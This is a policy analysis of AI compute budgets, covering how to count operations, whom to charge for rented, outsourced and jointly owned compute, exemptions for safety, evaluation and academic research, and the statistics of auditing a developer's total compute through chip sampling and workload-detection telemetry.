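Suppose a developer with a budget of 2 × 10^27 FLOP moves all its work from 16 bits to 8. If every operation counts the same, it can still perform 2 × 10^27 operations. If the rules weight operations by their bit length, as the American export rule did for chip speed, each one counts half as much and the developer can perform 4 × 10^27. If the rules measure time on the chip, it can perform about 3.1 × 10^27. Developers wouldn't train at 8 bits if it made their models much worse, so most of the increase in operations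 would be a real gain for them. Counting every operation equally is the strictest choice and probably the best. The rules should also cover arithmetic on whole numbers, as Executive Order 14110 did with its phrase "integer or floating-point operations", or developers would have a reason to switch to it.

Another choice is between the operations a chip could have performed and those it did perform. The time a run takes is

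chip-hours = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600).

Denain and Wu assume that pretraining achieves 15 to 35 percent of these chips' peak performance. A run of 10^26 FLOP at 16 bits would then take between 80 million and 190 million chip-hours. For reinforcement learning they assume lower utilisation, 5 to 20 percent in their main text but 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. Even specialists are therefore unsure how to convert between chip-hours and FLOP.

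Chip-hours are easier to audit than operations performed, and Dean and Larsen use them, converted into H100-equivalents. They list idle compute separately, including spare chips, downtime and new racks that haven't started work. But a budget in chip-hours loosens as engineers learn to keep the chips busier. Raising utilisation from 25 to 35 percent gives a developer 40 percent more operations from the same chip-hours. Such a budget also penalises reinforcement learning, which performs fewer operations per chip-hour. A budget in operations performed avoids both effects but requires better records. A regulator could use operations as the main measure and, when a developer's records are poor, fall back on chip-hours multiplied by a high assumed utilisation.

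The last question is whether to charge for recomputation. To save memory during training, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. If the forward pass takes one unit of compute and the backward pass two, repeating the whole forward pass raises the total from three units to four. The Frontier Model Forum would leave recomputation out. Two developers who train identical models would then report the same figure, but Casper and colleagues object that developers could use the exclusion as a loophole. For a budget, counting recomputation is more practical. If it were left out, an inspector who compared a developer's account with what its chips could have computed would find up to a quarter of the operations in such a run missing, and could not easily tell recomputation from a hidden experiment.

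## Charging rented and outsourced compute

Much AI training runs on chips that the developer rents, usually from a cloud company, so a budget needs a rule for whose account each operation counts against. Suppose a developer with a budget of 4 × 10^26 FLOP a year uses 3 × 10^26 on its own chips and 2 × 10^26 on rented ones. If the rules charge whoever operates the hardware, the developer has used 3 × 10^26 and has a quarter of its budget left. If they charge the customer who directs the work, the developer has used 5 × 10^26 and is a quarter over budget. If they charge both companies for the rented part, the two accounts add up to 7 × 10^26, although the chips performed only 5 × 10^26. Governments face the same question when a run spans several states.

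### Charging the operator

Operators are few and easy to find. A cloud company knows how many chips each customer rented and for how long, because it bills for them. A regulator could collect the year's totals from the operators without learning who the customers were.

A cloud company doesn't know what its customers' jobs are for. If the budget exempts external inference, the company has to rely on each customer's description of the work. It also has an incentive to accept any customer's claim to be running inference, because any other work counts against its own budget.

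The developer would be tempted to stop owning chips. In the example, it could sell its data centres to a leasing company and rent them back, which would reduce its charged compute to zero while it kept using the same chips. It could also rent from five cloud companies and draw on all five of their budgets.

Cloud prices would change too, because each cloud company would have a limited allowance to sell along with its chips. If the cloud company in the example also has a budget of 4 × 10^26, this one customer uses half of it. An hour of training would then cost more than an hour of inference on the same chips. Large developers could outbid universities and start-ups for the remaining allowance, and a cloud company that trained its own models would probably use its allowance for those first.

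### Charging the customer

If rented compute counts against the customer's budget, a developer can't get around its limit by renting instead of buying. The limit also applies to the company that decides what to train. Cloud prices should change less than if the compute counted against the cloud company's budget, because the cloud company has no allowance to ration, and a small customer far below its own budget pays the ordinary price.

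The developer knows its total compute use and the purpose of each job, but each supplier sees only the part it provides. In the example, the cloud company can confirm that it supplied 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but it can't tell that this puts the customer over budget. The developer might leave a supplier out of its report, or rent through a shell company, which is a form of splitting. The supplier has little reason to ask questions that could lose it a large sale.

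The large amounts of compute involved make this easier. Performing 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 64,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation. No supplier has many customers of that size, so a regulator could require thorough checks on those few and exempt the rest.

### Two records and one charge

Under a double-entry rule, both companies record the rented compute, but only the customer's budget pays for it. The accounts in the example would look like this, in units of 10^26 FLOP:

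| Company | Compute it operated | Compute it directed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 3 | 5 |
| Cloud company | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 5 |

Each column adds up to the total compute the chips performed, but the regulator charges only the right-hand column. To appear within its budget, the developer would have to report only 1 × 10^26 operations of rented compute. The cloud company's record would show twice that, so the developer could hide the excess only if the cloud company falsified its record to match.

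The comparison works only if the cloud company and the developer measure compute in the same way. Heim and colleagues describe both estimating it from rental time and measuring it directly, for example with counters on the chips. If the cloud company assumes 40 percent utilisation and the developer measures 30 percent, their records will show 2 × 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^26 operations for the same work, even if both companies are honest. The rules would have to prescribe one method, or a mismatch would be weak evidence of cheating.

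Double entry also adds paperwork. Heim and colleagues worry that duties like these could keep smaller firms out of the market and strengthen the largest cloud companies. A reporting threshold would help. If suppliers reported only customers who used more than 10^24 FLOP in a year (about 80 H100s running all year), most small customers would go unreported. A developer that wanted to hide 10^26 FLOP in a year would have to split it among a hundred suppliers.

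This seems the best of the three rules. It costs more than charging the operator, but it puts the limit on the right company. It also gives the regulator a second source of information on rented compute, though one that is only as reliable as the cloud company's knowledge of its customers.

### What cloud companies know about their customers

Heim and colleagues examined cloud companies' privacy policies and interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that providers already collect names, addresses and payment details, many of which a customer can fake. Providers also record the type of hardware and the hours of use, which a customer can hardly alter. For maintenance, they track power consumption and the traffic between machines, and some also track how busy each chip is. A customer can disguise these signals, but would probably lose some performance by doing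 so. Providers don't normally see the customer's code or data.

Cloud providers can more easily tell how much compute a customer used than what it was for. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that could tell AI jobs apart with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. But the researchers who tested the classifiers had mostly run those jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than in a commercial data centre. Even a 5 percent error rate could be too high if every false alarm goes to a regulator.

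Suppliers would need to verify which real company is behind each account, a practice banks call "know your customer". Executive Order 14110, which President Trump later revoked, would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models. In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules requiring these companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of all foreign customers and their beneficial owners. Critics objected that checking every foreign customer would intrude on privacy, make American suppliers less competitive and do little against cyberattacks.

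The scheme covered only foreign customers, while American developers reported their own training runs, so a compute budget that relied on it would have lacked a second record for most of the companies likely to reach the limit. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to large domestic customers, but thought this would probably need new legislation because the emergency powers behind the proposal apply to dealings with foreigners. They suggested that customers at the frontier undergo something like the "enhanced due diligence" that banks perform on risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company's owners.

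The compute thresholds in California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act apply to the developer of the model, whoever owns the chips, so they already resemble the customer rule. Heim and colleagues describe a separate European directive that has, since 2024, required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their power capacity, data traffic and energy use. Those reports cover a site's total consumption but don't show which customer was responsible for it, so they can't be matched to the compute counted for each developer.

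Identity checks across borders also raise privacy problems. European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues expect fewer problems with frontier customers, which are companies, because European privacy law mainly protects individuals.

### How greenhouse-gas accounts divide responsibility

Companies that report their greenhouse-gas emissions have faced the same problem for decades, since they share factories, lease equipment and buy electricity from one another. Many use the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's Corporate Standard. The World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD) and the World Resources Institute published the current edition in 2004. It offers two approaches to shared operations. Under the equity-share approach, a company counts emissions in proportion to its economic interest, normally the percentage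 it owns. Under the control approach, it counts all the emissions from operations it controls and none from the others. Control can be financial, meaning the power to direct an operation's financial and operating policies for economic gain, or operational, meaning full authority to introduce and carry out operating policies.

The standard uses an invented chemicals group, Holland Industries, to show how widely the results can differ. Holland owns 56 percent of Nallo but doesn't control it, so it counts 56 percent of Nallo's emissions under equity share and none under control. It owns 43 percent of QuickFix and does control it, so it counts 43 percent of QuickFix's emissions under equity share and all of them under control.

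Companies may choose their approach, which is tolerable in voluntary reports but would cause problems in a budget. Suppose two developers own a laboratory that uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. Developer A holds 60 percent, while developer B holds 40 percent and runs the laboratory. If A reports by equity share and B by operational control, they report 1.2 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^26, for a total of 3.2 × 10^26. If they swap methods, A reports nothing and B reports 0.8 × 10^26, so more than half of the compute goes uncounted. Developers trying to stay within budget would choose the methods that left compute uncounted. According to the standard, emissions trading schemes and some compulsory reporting programmes have to avoid double counting. A compute regulator would have to impose one method on all developers.

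The GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025), a working draft, would remove the equity share option, which only 2 percent of companies reporting to the disclosure organisation CDP used in 2023. The draft recommends financial control, so that emissions accounts cover the same entities as a company's consolidated financial statements. Companies could still use operational control if they explained why.

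A rule based on the operator is hard to apply to leases. Under the 2004 standard's financial-control approach, a company counts leased equipment only if the lease puts it on the company's balance sheet, while under operational control it counts whatever it operates. A developer that leases an entire data centre for ten years and runs it with its own staff could be the operator, but one that rents the same chips by the hour is not. The customer rule doesn't require deciding who the operator is, because both developers direct the work.

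The standard puts buyers' and sellers' emissions in separate categories, much like the two columns in the table. A power station counts its direct emissions under "scope 1", and the company that uses the electricity counts the same emissions under "scope 2". Two companies that follow the same approach never count the same tonne within one scope. Double counting occurs only if someone adds the scopes together.

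### Resellers and contractors

The WBCSD standard includes an example that applies well to compute resellers. A generator produces 100 megawatt-hours of electricity and emits 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A trader buys all of the electricity and sells it to a utility, which loses 5 megawatt-hours in its power lines and delivers the other 95 to a final user. Under scope 2, the utility counts 1 tonne and the final user counts 19. The trader consumed none of the electricity, so it may report the 20 tonnes only as optional information.

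A compute reseller could follow the same pattern. If it bought 2 × 10^26 FLOP, used 10^25 for its own experiments and sold the rest to a developer, 10^25 would count against its own budget and 1.9 × 10^26 against the developer's. This works only if the reseller discloses who its customers are. The simplest way to make it do so is to count any compute it can't attribute to someone else against its own budget. Resellers would then have a reason to check identities, although the checks would add to their prices.

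Deciding whom to charge for a contractor's compute is harder, because both companies direct the work. When a developer orders a custom model, the contractor's engineers decide how to train it, but the developer decides to have it made and receives it. If the contractor were charged, the developer could keep training off its own account by outsourcing it. DHL Express Nordic, a delivery company, found that 98 percent of its emissions in Sweden came from the transport firms it hired. Under the 2004 standard, these emissions belong to "scope 3", which companies may leave out.

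*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would count compute that a developer obtains through purchases and partnerships, including outsourced work. This suggests that compute used for custom training or to produce custom data should count against the client's budget. The contractor would state the FLOP on its invoice and keep a matching record. If the contractor refused to disclose the figure, the regulator could estimate it from the price of the work and the market price of compute.

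Data sold off the shelf needs different treatment. If a contractor uses 10^26 FLOP to make a data set and sells it to ten developers, charging each of them in full would count 10^27 FLOP in total. Charging each a tenth would mean recalculating every share whenever another developer bought the data. It is simpler to charge the contractor, provided that it has its own budget, and to treat a data set with only one buyer as custom work. A contractor could still find a second buyer just to avoid that classification. The AI Futures Project's proposed ban on buying AI-generated data would prevent this, but it would also end an ordinary trade.

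### Joint ventures, shareholders and in-house clouds

In a joint venture, the control approach charges all the compute to the partner that controls the venture, so the other partner shares the results without using any of its own budget. The equity share approach divides the charge between the partners, and the total is correct as long as both use it. But two developers with budgets of 4 × 10^26 FLOP each could then pool 8 × 10^26 FLOP in one model that they both own. A limit on single models would prevent this, and so would the shared budget already suggested for companies that develop models together. But a shared budget would be excessive for a venture that uses a twentieth of each partner's budget. Equity share is probably good enough for small ventures, with a shared budget for large ones.

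Control is a better test than equity share for ordinary shareholders, as it is for corporate groups. If a developer could pass its charges on to its owners, it could free up budget by selling shares to pension funds, which don't train models. If the developer kept its full charge and its owners were also charged for their share, the same operations would be counted twice. For example, a cloud company that owned 20 percent of the example developer would be charged 10^26 FLOP that was already on the developer's account.

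Minority stakes still matter because they make the second record less reliable. Heim and colleagues point out that a cloud company with close financial ties to a developer has an unusually strong incentive to join it in false reporting, since both profit when the developer advances quickly. They suggest more outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and, in the longer term, rules that guarantee the two companies some independence from each other. Antitrust law might also limit the closest partnerships.

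A developer that runs its own data centres has no supplier whose records can be checked against its own. In the example, the developer supplies the figures in both columns for 3 × 10^26 of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Heim and colleagues would apply their rules to in-house computing as well, so that a large technology company couldn't escape them by saying it had no customers. They accept that this may require direct inspections. Double entry is therefore most useful for developers that rent from independent suppliers and adds little for those that own most of their chips.

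### A developer that changes hands in mid-year

Suppose developer X has used 3 × 10^26 FLOP of its 4 × 10^26 budget by 1 July, when it buys developer Y, which has used 1 × 10^26 of an equal budget. If X takes over Y's unused budget, the merged company can use another 4 × 10^26 FLOP that year, and developers can increase their budgets by buying small laboratories.

The greenhouse-gas standard recommends that a company that makes a significant acquisition recalculate its emissions for the whole year, as if it had owned the new business since January. This makes years comparable, but the same rule would be harsh if applied to a compute budget. X and Y would share one budget of 4 × 10^26 FLOP, all of which they had already used. If Y had used any more, the merged company would be in breach on its first day, although neither developer had broken its own limit.

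A fairer rule would add Y's budget only for the part of the year when Y was independent. The merged company would then get 4 × 10^26 plus half of 4 × 10^26, or 6 × 10^26 for the year, and would have 2 × 10^26 left. A purchase on 2 January would add almost nothing. With a rolling window, the extra allowance would shrink daily over the following twelve months.

When a developer sells a laboratory, the compute that the laboratory has already used should stay charged to the seller until the accounting period ends. Under the greenhouse-gas standard, by contrast, a company that sells a division removes that division's past emissions from the base year it uses for comparison. If a compute budget treated past compute the same way, a developer could use up its allowance, sell the laboratory that did the training, keep a copy of the model and start again. The compute total for any single model should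 also apply to every copy of that model.

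## Exempting safety, evaluation and academic research

Almost all safety experiments, model tests and university projects are far too small to reach a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for a single run, but a company-wide total includes them. If the example developer has a budget of 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year, any compute it uses to study how its models fail is unavailable for the next model, and a company under commercial pressure may well cut the studies first. Exempting this work removes that incentive but gives the developer a reason to label other work as exempt. Its fleet can perform more than six times the budget in a year, so an unlimited exemption could make the budget meaningless.

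Drafters would have to treat safety research, evaluation and academic research separately, because a company could misuse each exemption in a different way.

### Safety research that also improves capabilities

Casper and colleagues would not count compute used for activities that only reduce risks to society. Little safety research fits that description. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want, but also makes it a better product.

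Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this overlap in *Safetywashing*. They scored the capabilities of 26 chat models using the weighted mix of 12 standard tests that best captured the differences between the models. They then checked whether higher-scoring models also ranked higher on tests researchers use to measure safety. For MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions meant to measure alignment with human preferences, the correlation was 78.7 percent. The average correlation between two capability tests was lower, at 67.5 percent.

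MT-Bench scores had a correlation of 79.8 percent with training compute. A developer could therefore defend an enormous training run as alignment research by pointing to a higher score that almost any larger run would have produced. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when someone presents a gain in capability as progress on safety. They also found it hard to predict which safety tests would track capabilities, so an official who sorted projects by their descriptions would probably make many mistakes.

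Ren and colleagues' results come from models released by 2024 and concern tests rather than research projects. They don't show that safety research in general improves capabilities. The researchers also cite methods that made models much more robust without necessarily making them more capable.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a newer technique that adds synthetic data to a model's pretraining text to make the model better aligned, with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. But this safety work is part of an ordinary pretraining run. If the added data makes up 1 percent of the text in a run of 10^26 FLOP, a rule could reasonably exempt 10^24 FLOP, while a developer might claim an exemption for the whole run. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is similarly mixed with the rest of post-training. It seems simplest to count all post-training against the budget, since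 few companies would release a model without it.

Safety research could speed up AI development even if it taught nobody how to build a stronger model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues, without measuring the effect, that alignment problems may hold back capabilities, because nobody can make good use of an uncontrollable system for automated research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure. If so, when a company hands its research to AI agents, exempt compute may produce capability gains more readily than safety gains.

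### Publishing exempt safety work

The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could separate safety research from capabilities research, because companies know far more about the work and most of it combines the two. Its proposed safety floor instead relies on companies publishing the research they do with their safety compute, so a company that used this compute for capabilities research would bear the full expense and share the benefit with all its competitors.

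The group thinks its starting floor of around 5 percent is low enough to tolerate even if companies in effect used all of it for capabilities. By default, a company would publish the results and code of every job it ran on this compute, except for categories of code that the rules excluded in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Safety researchers who wanted to withhold more could ask third-party auditors, who would decide case by case. The auditors would have full access to the records of the work and would be instructed to make sure that any capabilities progress was public. The government would adjust these terms until the compute seemed to produce safety progress without too much capabilities progress, and then raise the floor to something like 25 percent.

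The initial floor would require little. Safety work used very roughly 4 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2026, based on the company's figures (6 percent of the two thirds that went to R&D and internal use). A 25 percent floor would require about six times that share.

It matters that auditors, rather than companies, would approve redactions. The 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) let developers redact their published safety protocols for reasons that included protecting trade secrets. METR, which evaluates frontier AI, gave companies similar discretion in its Frontier Risk Report. The person who ran that project writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that for months only a few people at METR could see and discuss all the information, and that many new considerations came up when they could finally talk to more of their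 peers.

The author would prefer companies to publish all their AI research, but accepts that this would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property. The AI Futures Project included full publication in Plan A but is less supportive of the United States doing this alone, so its domestic plan covers only safety research. Publication on this scale would partly restore an older practice. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI published detailed information on GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in 2020.

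The AI Futures Project concedes that stricter publication rules could make the research less useful. A company might keep its production code and best algorithms out of any experiment it had to publish, and so study models unlike the ones it was building. The group therefore thinks an alternative is competitive with its main proposal. The company could keep its results private, while auditors checked that the compute went to safety research and estimated how much the company would gain from using any capability insights in its frontier models. The government would adjust the floor based on those estimated gains.

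This would let researchers work on the real models, but auditors would again have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. A project's gains would also be hard to estimate, because they needn't be proportional to the compute it uses. A project that used 10^24 FLOP might discover how to halve the compute needed for training, which would be worth as much to the example developer as a second budget of 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

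Both versions depend on auditors having access. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's proposal objected that METR's employee-level access at Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could withdraw it once an audit might constrain training. Another commenter contrasted this with bank examiners, who have a legal right of access. If a company won't let auditors see work that it wants exempted, the regulator can at least respond simply, by counting that work against the company's budget.

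Publication has another weakness if the aim is to slow the whole field, because it removes one company's advantage from a discovery by giving it to everyone. The AI Futures Project's modelling allows for some of this effect by treating the 25 percent safety floor as an extra 5 percent for capabilities. For the example fleet, 25 percent is about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than the entire budget. On the same assumption, exempting that much safety research would be like adding 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP to the budget.

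The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would favour a broader range of work. If automated AI research passed a danger threshold, the institute would encourage companies to move resources to serving customers, making models safer or making society more resilient. Resilience projects deserve support, but exempting them would give auditors another broad category to police.

### Evaluation and fine-tuning to reveal abilities

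Evaluation means finding out what a model can do and how it behaves. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, with alignment research, which has to show that nobody can make a system do certain things. If testers make n independent attempts to cause a failure and none succeeds, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million attempts. Even that many may miss an attack the testers didn't think of.

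Thorough testing is still cheap compared with training. Generating a token takes about two FLOP for each weight the model uses. For a model that uses 2 × 10^11 weights per token, three million attempts of a million tokens each would take

2 × 2 × 10^11 × 10^6 × 3 × 10^6 ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is less than a thousandth of the example developer's budget. A hundred such tests would use 6 percent of it.

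A rule could exempt inference used to test models, on the condition that its outputs never enter training. Otherwise, a developer could generate graded attempts for reinforcement learning without counting the compute against its budget. The exemption should cover only tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards. Tests that help a developer choose between training methods are part of capabilities research and should count toward the budget. AI systems that monitor a developer's internal agents could be exempt on the same terms as safety tests, since better monitoring can take a lot of compute and a developer shouldn't have to give up training to do it.

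Some evaluation involves training. Prompts alone may not show everything a model can do, so testers may fine-tune a copy on the relevant tasks, as the AI Futures Project's auditors would. But if the fine-tuning works, the copy is more useful than the original. The rule could exempt the fine-tuning if the developer registered the copy, used it only for tests, trained nothing on its outputs and deleted it afterwards. If the developer later used the copy for anything else, the regulator would count the fine-tuning against the developer's compute budget.

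This exemption needs a ceiling, which could be a fraction of the compute that trained the original model. One possible ceiling is a third. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than that share of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a third would be 3.3 × 10^25, more than three times the European threshold for an entire model. Even 15 percent, the level at which Pistillo and Villalobos would start counting fine-tuning, would allow 1.5 × 10^25. One percent, or 10^24 FLOP, seems a safer starting point. The ceiling should cover all test copies of a model together, because otherwise a developer could get around it by dividing the work among several copies.

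The AI Futures Project faces a similar choice in its separate proposal to limit which models companies may use for AI research. It would like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

### Academic research

The simplest way to protect academic research is to set a minimum size below which the regulator counts nothing. Scher and colleagues do this in MIRI's draft treaty, setting lower limits of 10^22 FLOP for a training run and 16 H100s for a cluster. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could do about 20 runs of that size in a year. The treaty's restrictions on research would still apply, with explicit exemptions for applications such as self-driving cars.

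The minimum for counting compute towards a budget should apply to an organisation's yearly total. If it applied to single jobs, a company could split 10^27 FLOP into just over 100,000 jobs, each slightly below 10^22, and none of them would count towards its budget. With a yearly minimum of 10^24 FLOP per institution, a company could still fund experiments at 100 universities and get nearly 10^26 FLOP of uncounted research, about 5 percent of the example developer's budget. The customer rule would prevent this if the regulator knew that the company was directing the work.

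A government could also create a public pool of computing that researchers apply to use. California's SB 53 creates a public cloud called CalCompute, and New York supports the Empire AI consortium, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The pool's chips limit how many operations it can perform, so a state could subtract that maximum from its national ceiling in advance. A company could gain access to the pool by paying for a professor's project and placing its own staff on it. The pool's managers could require applicants to disclose such ties and publish their results, and could charge the company for projects it directed. The drawback is that the managers would also decide which large academic projects went ahead.

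An exemption for institutions is the easiest kind for universities to use, but also for companies to abuse. The version of New York's law that takes effect in January 2027 exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are engaged in academic research (New York State Senate, *Exceptions*, 2026). It also exempts the Empire AI consortium, without that qualification. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California has no similar exemption for academic institutions. The AI Alliance, which campaigned against the 2025 New York bill, complained that the bill had no exception for companies' research and development or internal use.

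Similar wording would have much larger effects in a budget than in a law that only imposes duties. Suppose the example developer gave 50,000 H100-equivalents to a university. In a year they could perform

5 × 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP,

nearly a third of the developer's own budget. The university could use them to compare training methods and publish the results, which is perfectly ordinary academic research. But if the company saw the results several months before anyone else, it would have bought a large research programme without using any of its allowance.

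The 2025 text of New York's act covered one kind of university partnership. If someone transferred all intellectual property rights in a frontier model, the recipient became the "large developer" with duties under the act. A university could have avoided this clause by keeping some rights in the model. The clause also didn't cover training methods or data, which may be worth more to a company than the model. A later amendment, as published by the New York State Senate, repeals and replaces the article that contained the clause.

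A small yearly minimum combined with a public pool therefore seems better than exempting universities as such. Small laboratories could work without paperwork, and larger projects would have a fixed total. If a company funded a project in return for early access, the compute should count against the company's budget, as it would for custom work from any other contractor.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention's limits

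The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Verification Annex* provides a precedent for exemptions with ceilings. The Convention bans chemical weapons, but it lets states have small quantities of the chemicals it controls most tightly, the Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents such as sarin. States may use them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes (such as testing protective equipment).

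A state may hold at most 1 tonne of these chemicals in total at any time and acquire at most 1 tonne in any year, counting production, transfers and withdrawals from old weapons stocks. It must be able to justify the types and quantities for the permitted purposes, so it isn't automatically entitled to the full tonne. Within the national total, the annex sets limits for each kind of facility.

| Place of production | Permitted purposes | Limit per year | Declarations and inspections |
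|---|---|---|---|
| A single small-scale facility | All four | 1 tonne, the state's total | Yes |
| One additional facility | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g each | No |

The annex also limits equipment. In the small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres. For each declared facility, the state must report the past year's activity within 90 days of the end of the year and declare the next year's planned production before that year begins. Inspectors visit these sites and monitor them with instruments. States may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to other parties to the Convention, normally with 30 days' notice, and the recipient may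 not pass them on to a third state.

The facility limits and the national total work together like a per-run limit and a budget. The annex doesn't cap the number of research facilities that may make 10 kg a year, but 100 of them making the full amount would use up the state's whole tonne. Laboratories that make less than 100 g aren't inspected, but it would take more than 10,000 of them to produce a tonne. If a state set aside 10^27 FLOP a year for exempt research, the same ratio would leave institutions that used less than 10^23 FLOP uncounted. That is about half of what 16 H100s deliver in a year, and ten times stricter than the 10^24 FLOP in the university example.

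The Chemical Weapons Convention treats protective work more strictly than medical work, allowing it at only one additional facility and in no undeclared laboratories. This makes sense because people developing defences against a weapon may have to make its active ingredient. Fine-tuning a model to reveal dangerous abilities is similar, so developers should probably declare it however little compute it takes.

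The comparison with chemicals is limited because an inspector can weigh a chemical and analyse a sample, but no instrument can show whether a computing operation served safety or capabilities. A small AI experiment can also improve a training run thousands of times its size. A ceiling on exempt compute therefore limits how much capabilities research a company can disguise as exempt work, but not how valuable the results may be.

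### Whether every exemption needs a ceiling

Suppose a developer has a compute budget B and may use up to E more for exempt work. Even if it mislabels capabilities work as exempt, it can use no more than B + E for capabilities. The regulator could instead raise the budget to B + E and exempt nothing, but the developer could then lawfully use all of it for capabilities. A capped exemption is therefore never looser than a budget of the same total size, and it is tighter if auditors catch even some of the mislabelling. Its disadvantage is the cost of the records and audits.

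The AI Futures Project's reason for starting at 5 percent suggests setting E at the most extra capabilities work the regulator could tolerate if the exemption failed completely. But 5 percent of the example fleet's compute is almost a third of the budget, and that amount would grow with the fleet. A fixed ceiling, or a percentage of the budget, would be safer. With E at 2 × 10^26, the developer could use at most 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP a year for capabilities.

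A ceiling on exempt safety research could discourage that research, because a developer that reached it would have to use its ordinary budget for any further safety work and might decide not to do any. The regulator could raise the ceiling as auditing improved, much as the AI Futures Project would raise its floor for external inference. That plan also limits safety research, since a 70 percent floor leaves at most 30 percent of compute for safety and everything else. An absolute budget without an inference floor has no such limit, so the exemption needs its own ceiling.

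The case for a ceiling on exempt compute is weaker for evaluation, because a developer might run out just as a test revealed something alarming, and would then have a reason to stop investigating. Outside assessors should be able to order more tests. Under the customer rule, that compute wouldn't count against the developer's budget, because the assessors would be directing the work. Routine tests use so little compute that it may be easier to raise the budget slightly and require developers to run them, since an exemption alone wouldn't ensure that anyone did.

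For academic research, the state needs a ceiling on all exempt compute as well as on each institution's, because the total grows with the number of institutions. If it reserved 10^27 FLOP of a national ceiling of 10^28 for this research, five developers sharing the rest equally would get 1.8 × 10^27 each instead of 2 × 10^27. If it exempted universities without a ceiling, the developers would keep their full allowances, but the country could exceed 10^28 FLOP by however much the universities and their partners used.

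## Checking a whole account compared with detecting one large run

An inspector enforcing a limit on single training runs only has to find evidence of one forbidden run. Under a compute budget, a developer can exceed its total through thousands of individually lawful jobs, so the inspector has to establish what all the developer's chips did during the year, which of that work counts against the budget, and how much it adds up to.

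### Searching for a run and measuring a total

Suppose a forbidden run uses 5 percent of a developer's chips, and each chip keeps a record of its work. An inspector who examines one chip at random has a 5 percent chance of finding the run. The chance that n checks find it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^n,

which is about 95 percent for n = 60. The size of the fleet hardly matters, because the result depends on the share of chips that the run uses.

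This way of sampling chips comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) by Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard. Software built into each chip would save a fingerprint of the model weights held in the chip's memory at random moments, perhaps once every ten days. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints on sampled chips matched the transcripts. Fingerprints saved before a run passes the limit prove nothing, so Shavit's guarantee covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit.

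Shavit's formula implies that inspectors would need to check about 62 chips a month from the example fleet of a million H100-equivalents to have a 90 percent chance of catching a month-long violation of a 10^26 FLOP limit. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would require about 6,300 a month, because a smaller run uses fewer chips. Shavit also estimated the staff needed to police runs of about 10^25 FLOP across ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2021.

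Measuring a total takes far more checks. If 30 percent of the fleet's work counts against the budget, estimating that share to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, takes

1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.01² ≈ 8,070

random samples, each of one chip at one moment in the year. For the example fleet, one percentage point is 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the American threshold for a single model. To shrink the margin to a tenth of a point, the inspector would need a hundred times as many samples, or about 807,000.

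More samples also don't correct mistakes in classifying the work. The software in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* told training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It recognised 98.9 percent of training and mistook 3.06 percent of other work for training. If only training counted, and made up 30 percent of the fleet's work, software with those error rates would report

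0.30 × 0.989 + 0.70 × 0.0306 ≈ 31.8 percent.

The extra 1.8 points come to about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP that the developer never used for training, and taking more samples would not reduce this error.

A statistician could subtract this error if the rates were stable, but a developer can change them by disguising its work. The software's accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads. If the example developer disguised a tenth of its fleet's work and the software recognised 60 percent of that, the regulator would miss 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a quarter of a 2 × 10^27 budget. The software also detects only training, while a broad count would include the inference used for internal agents and synthetic data.

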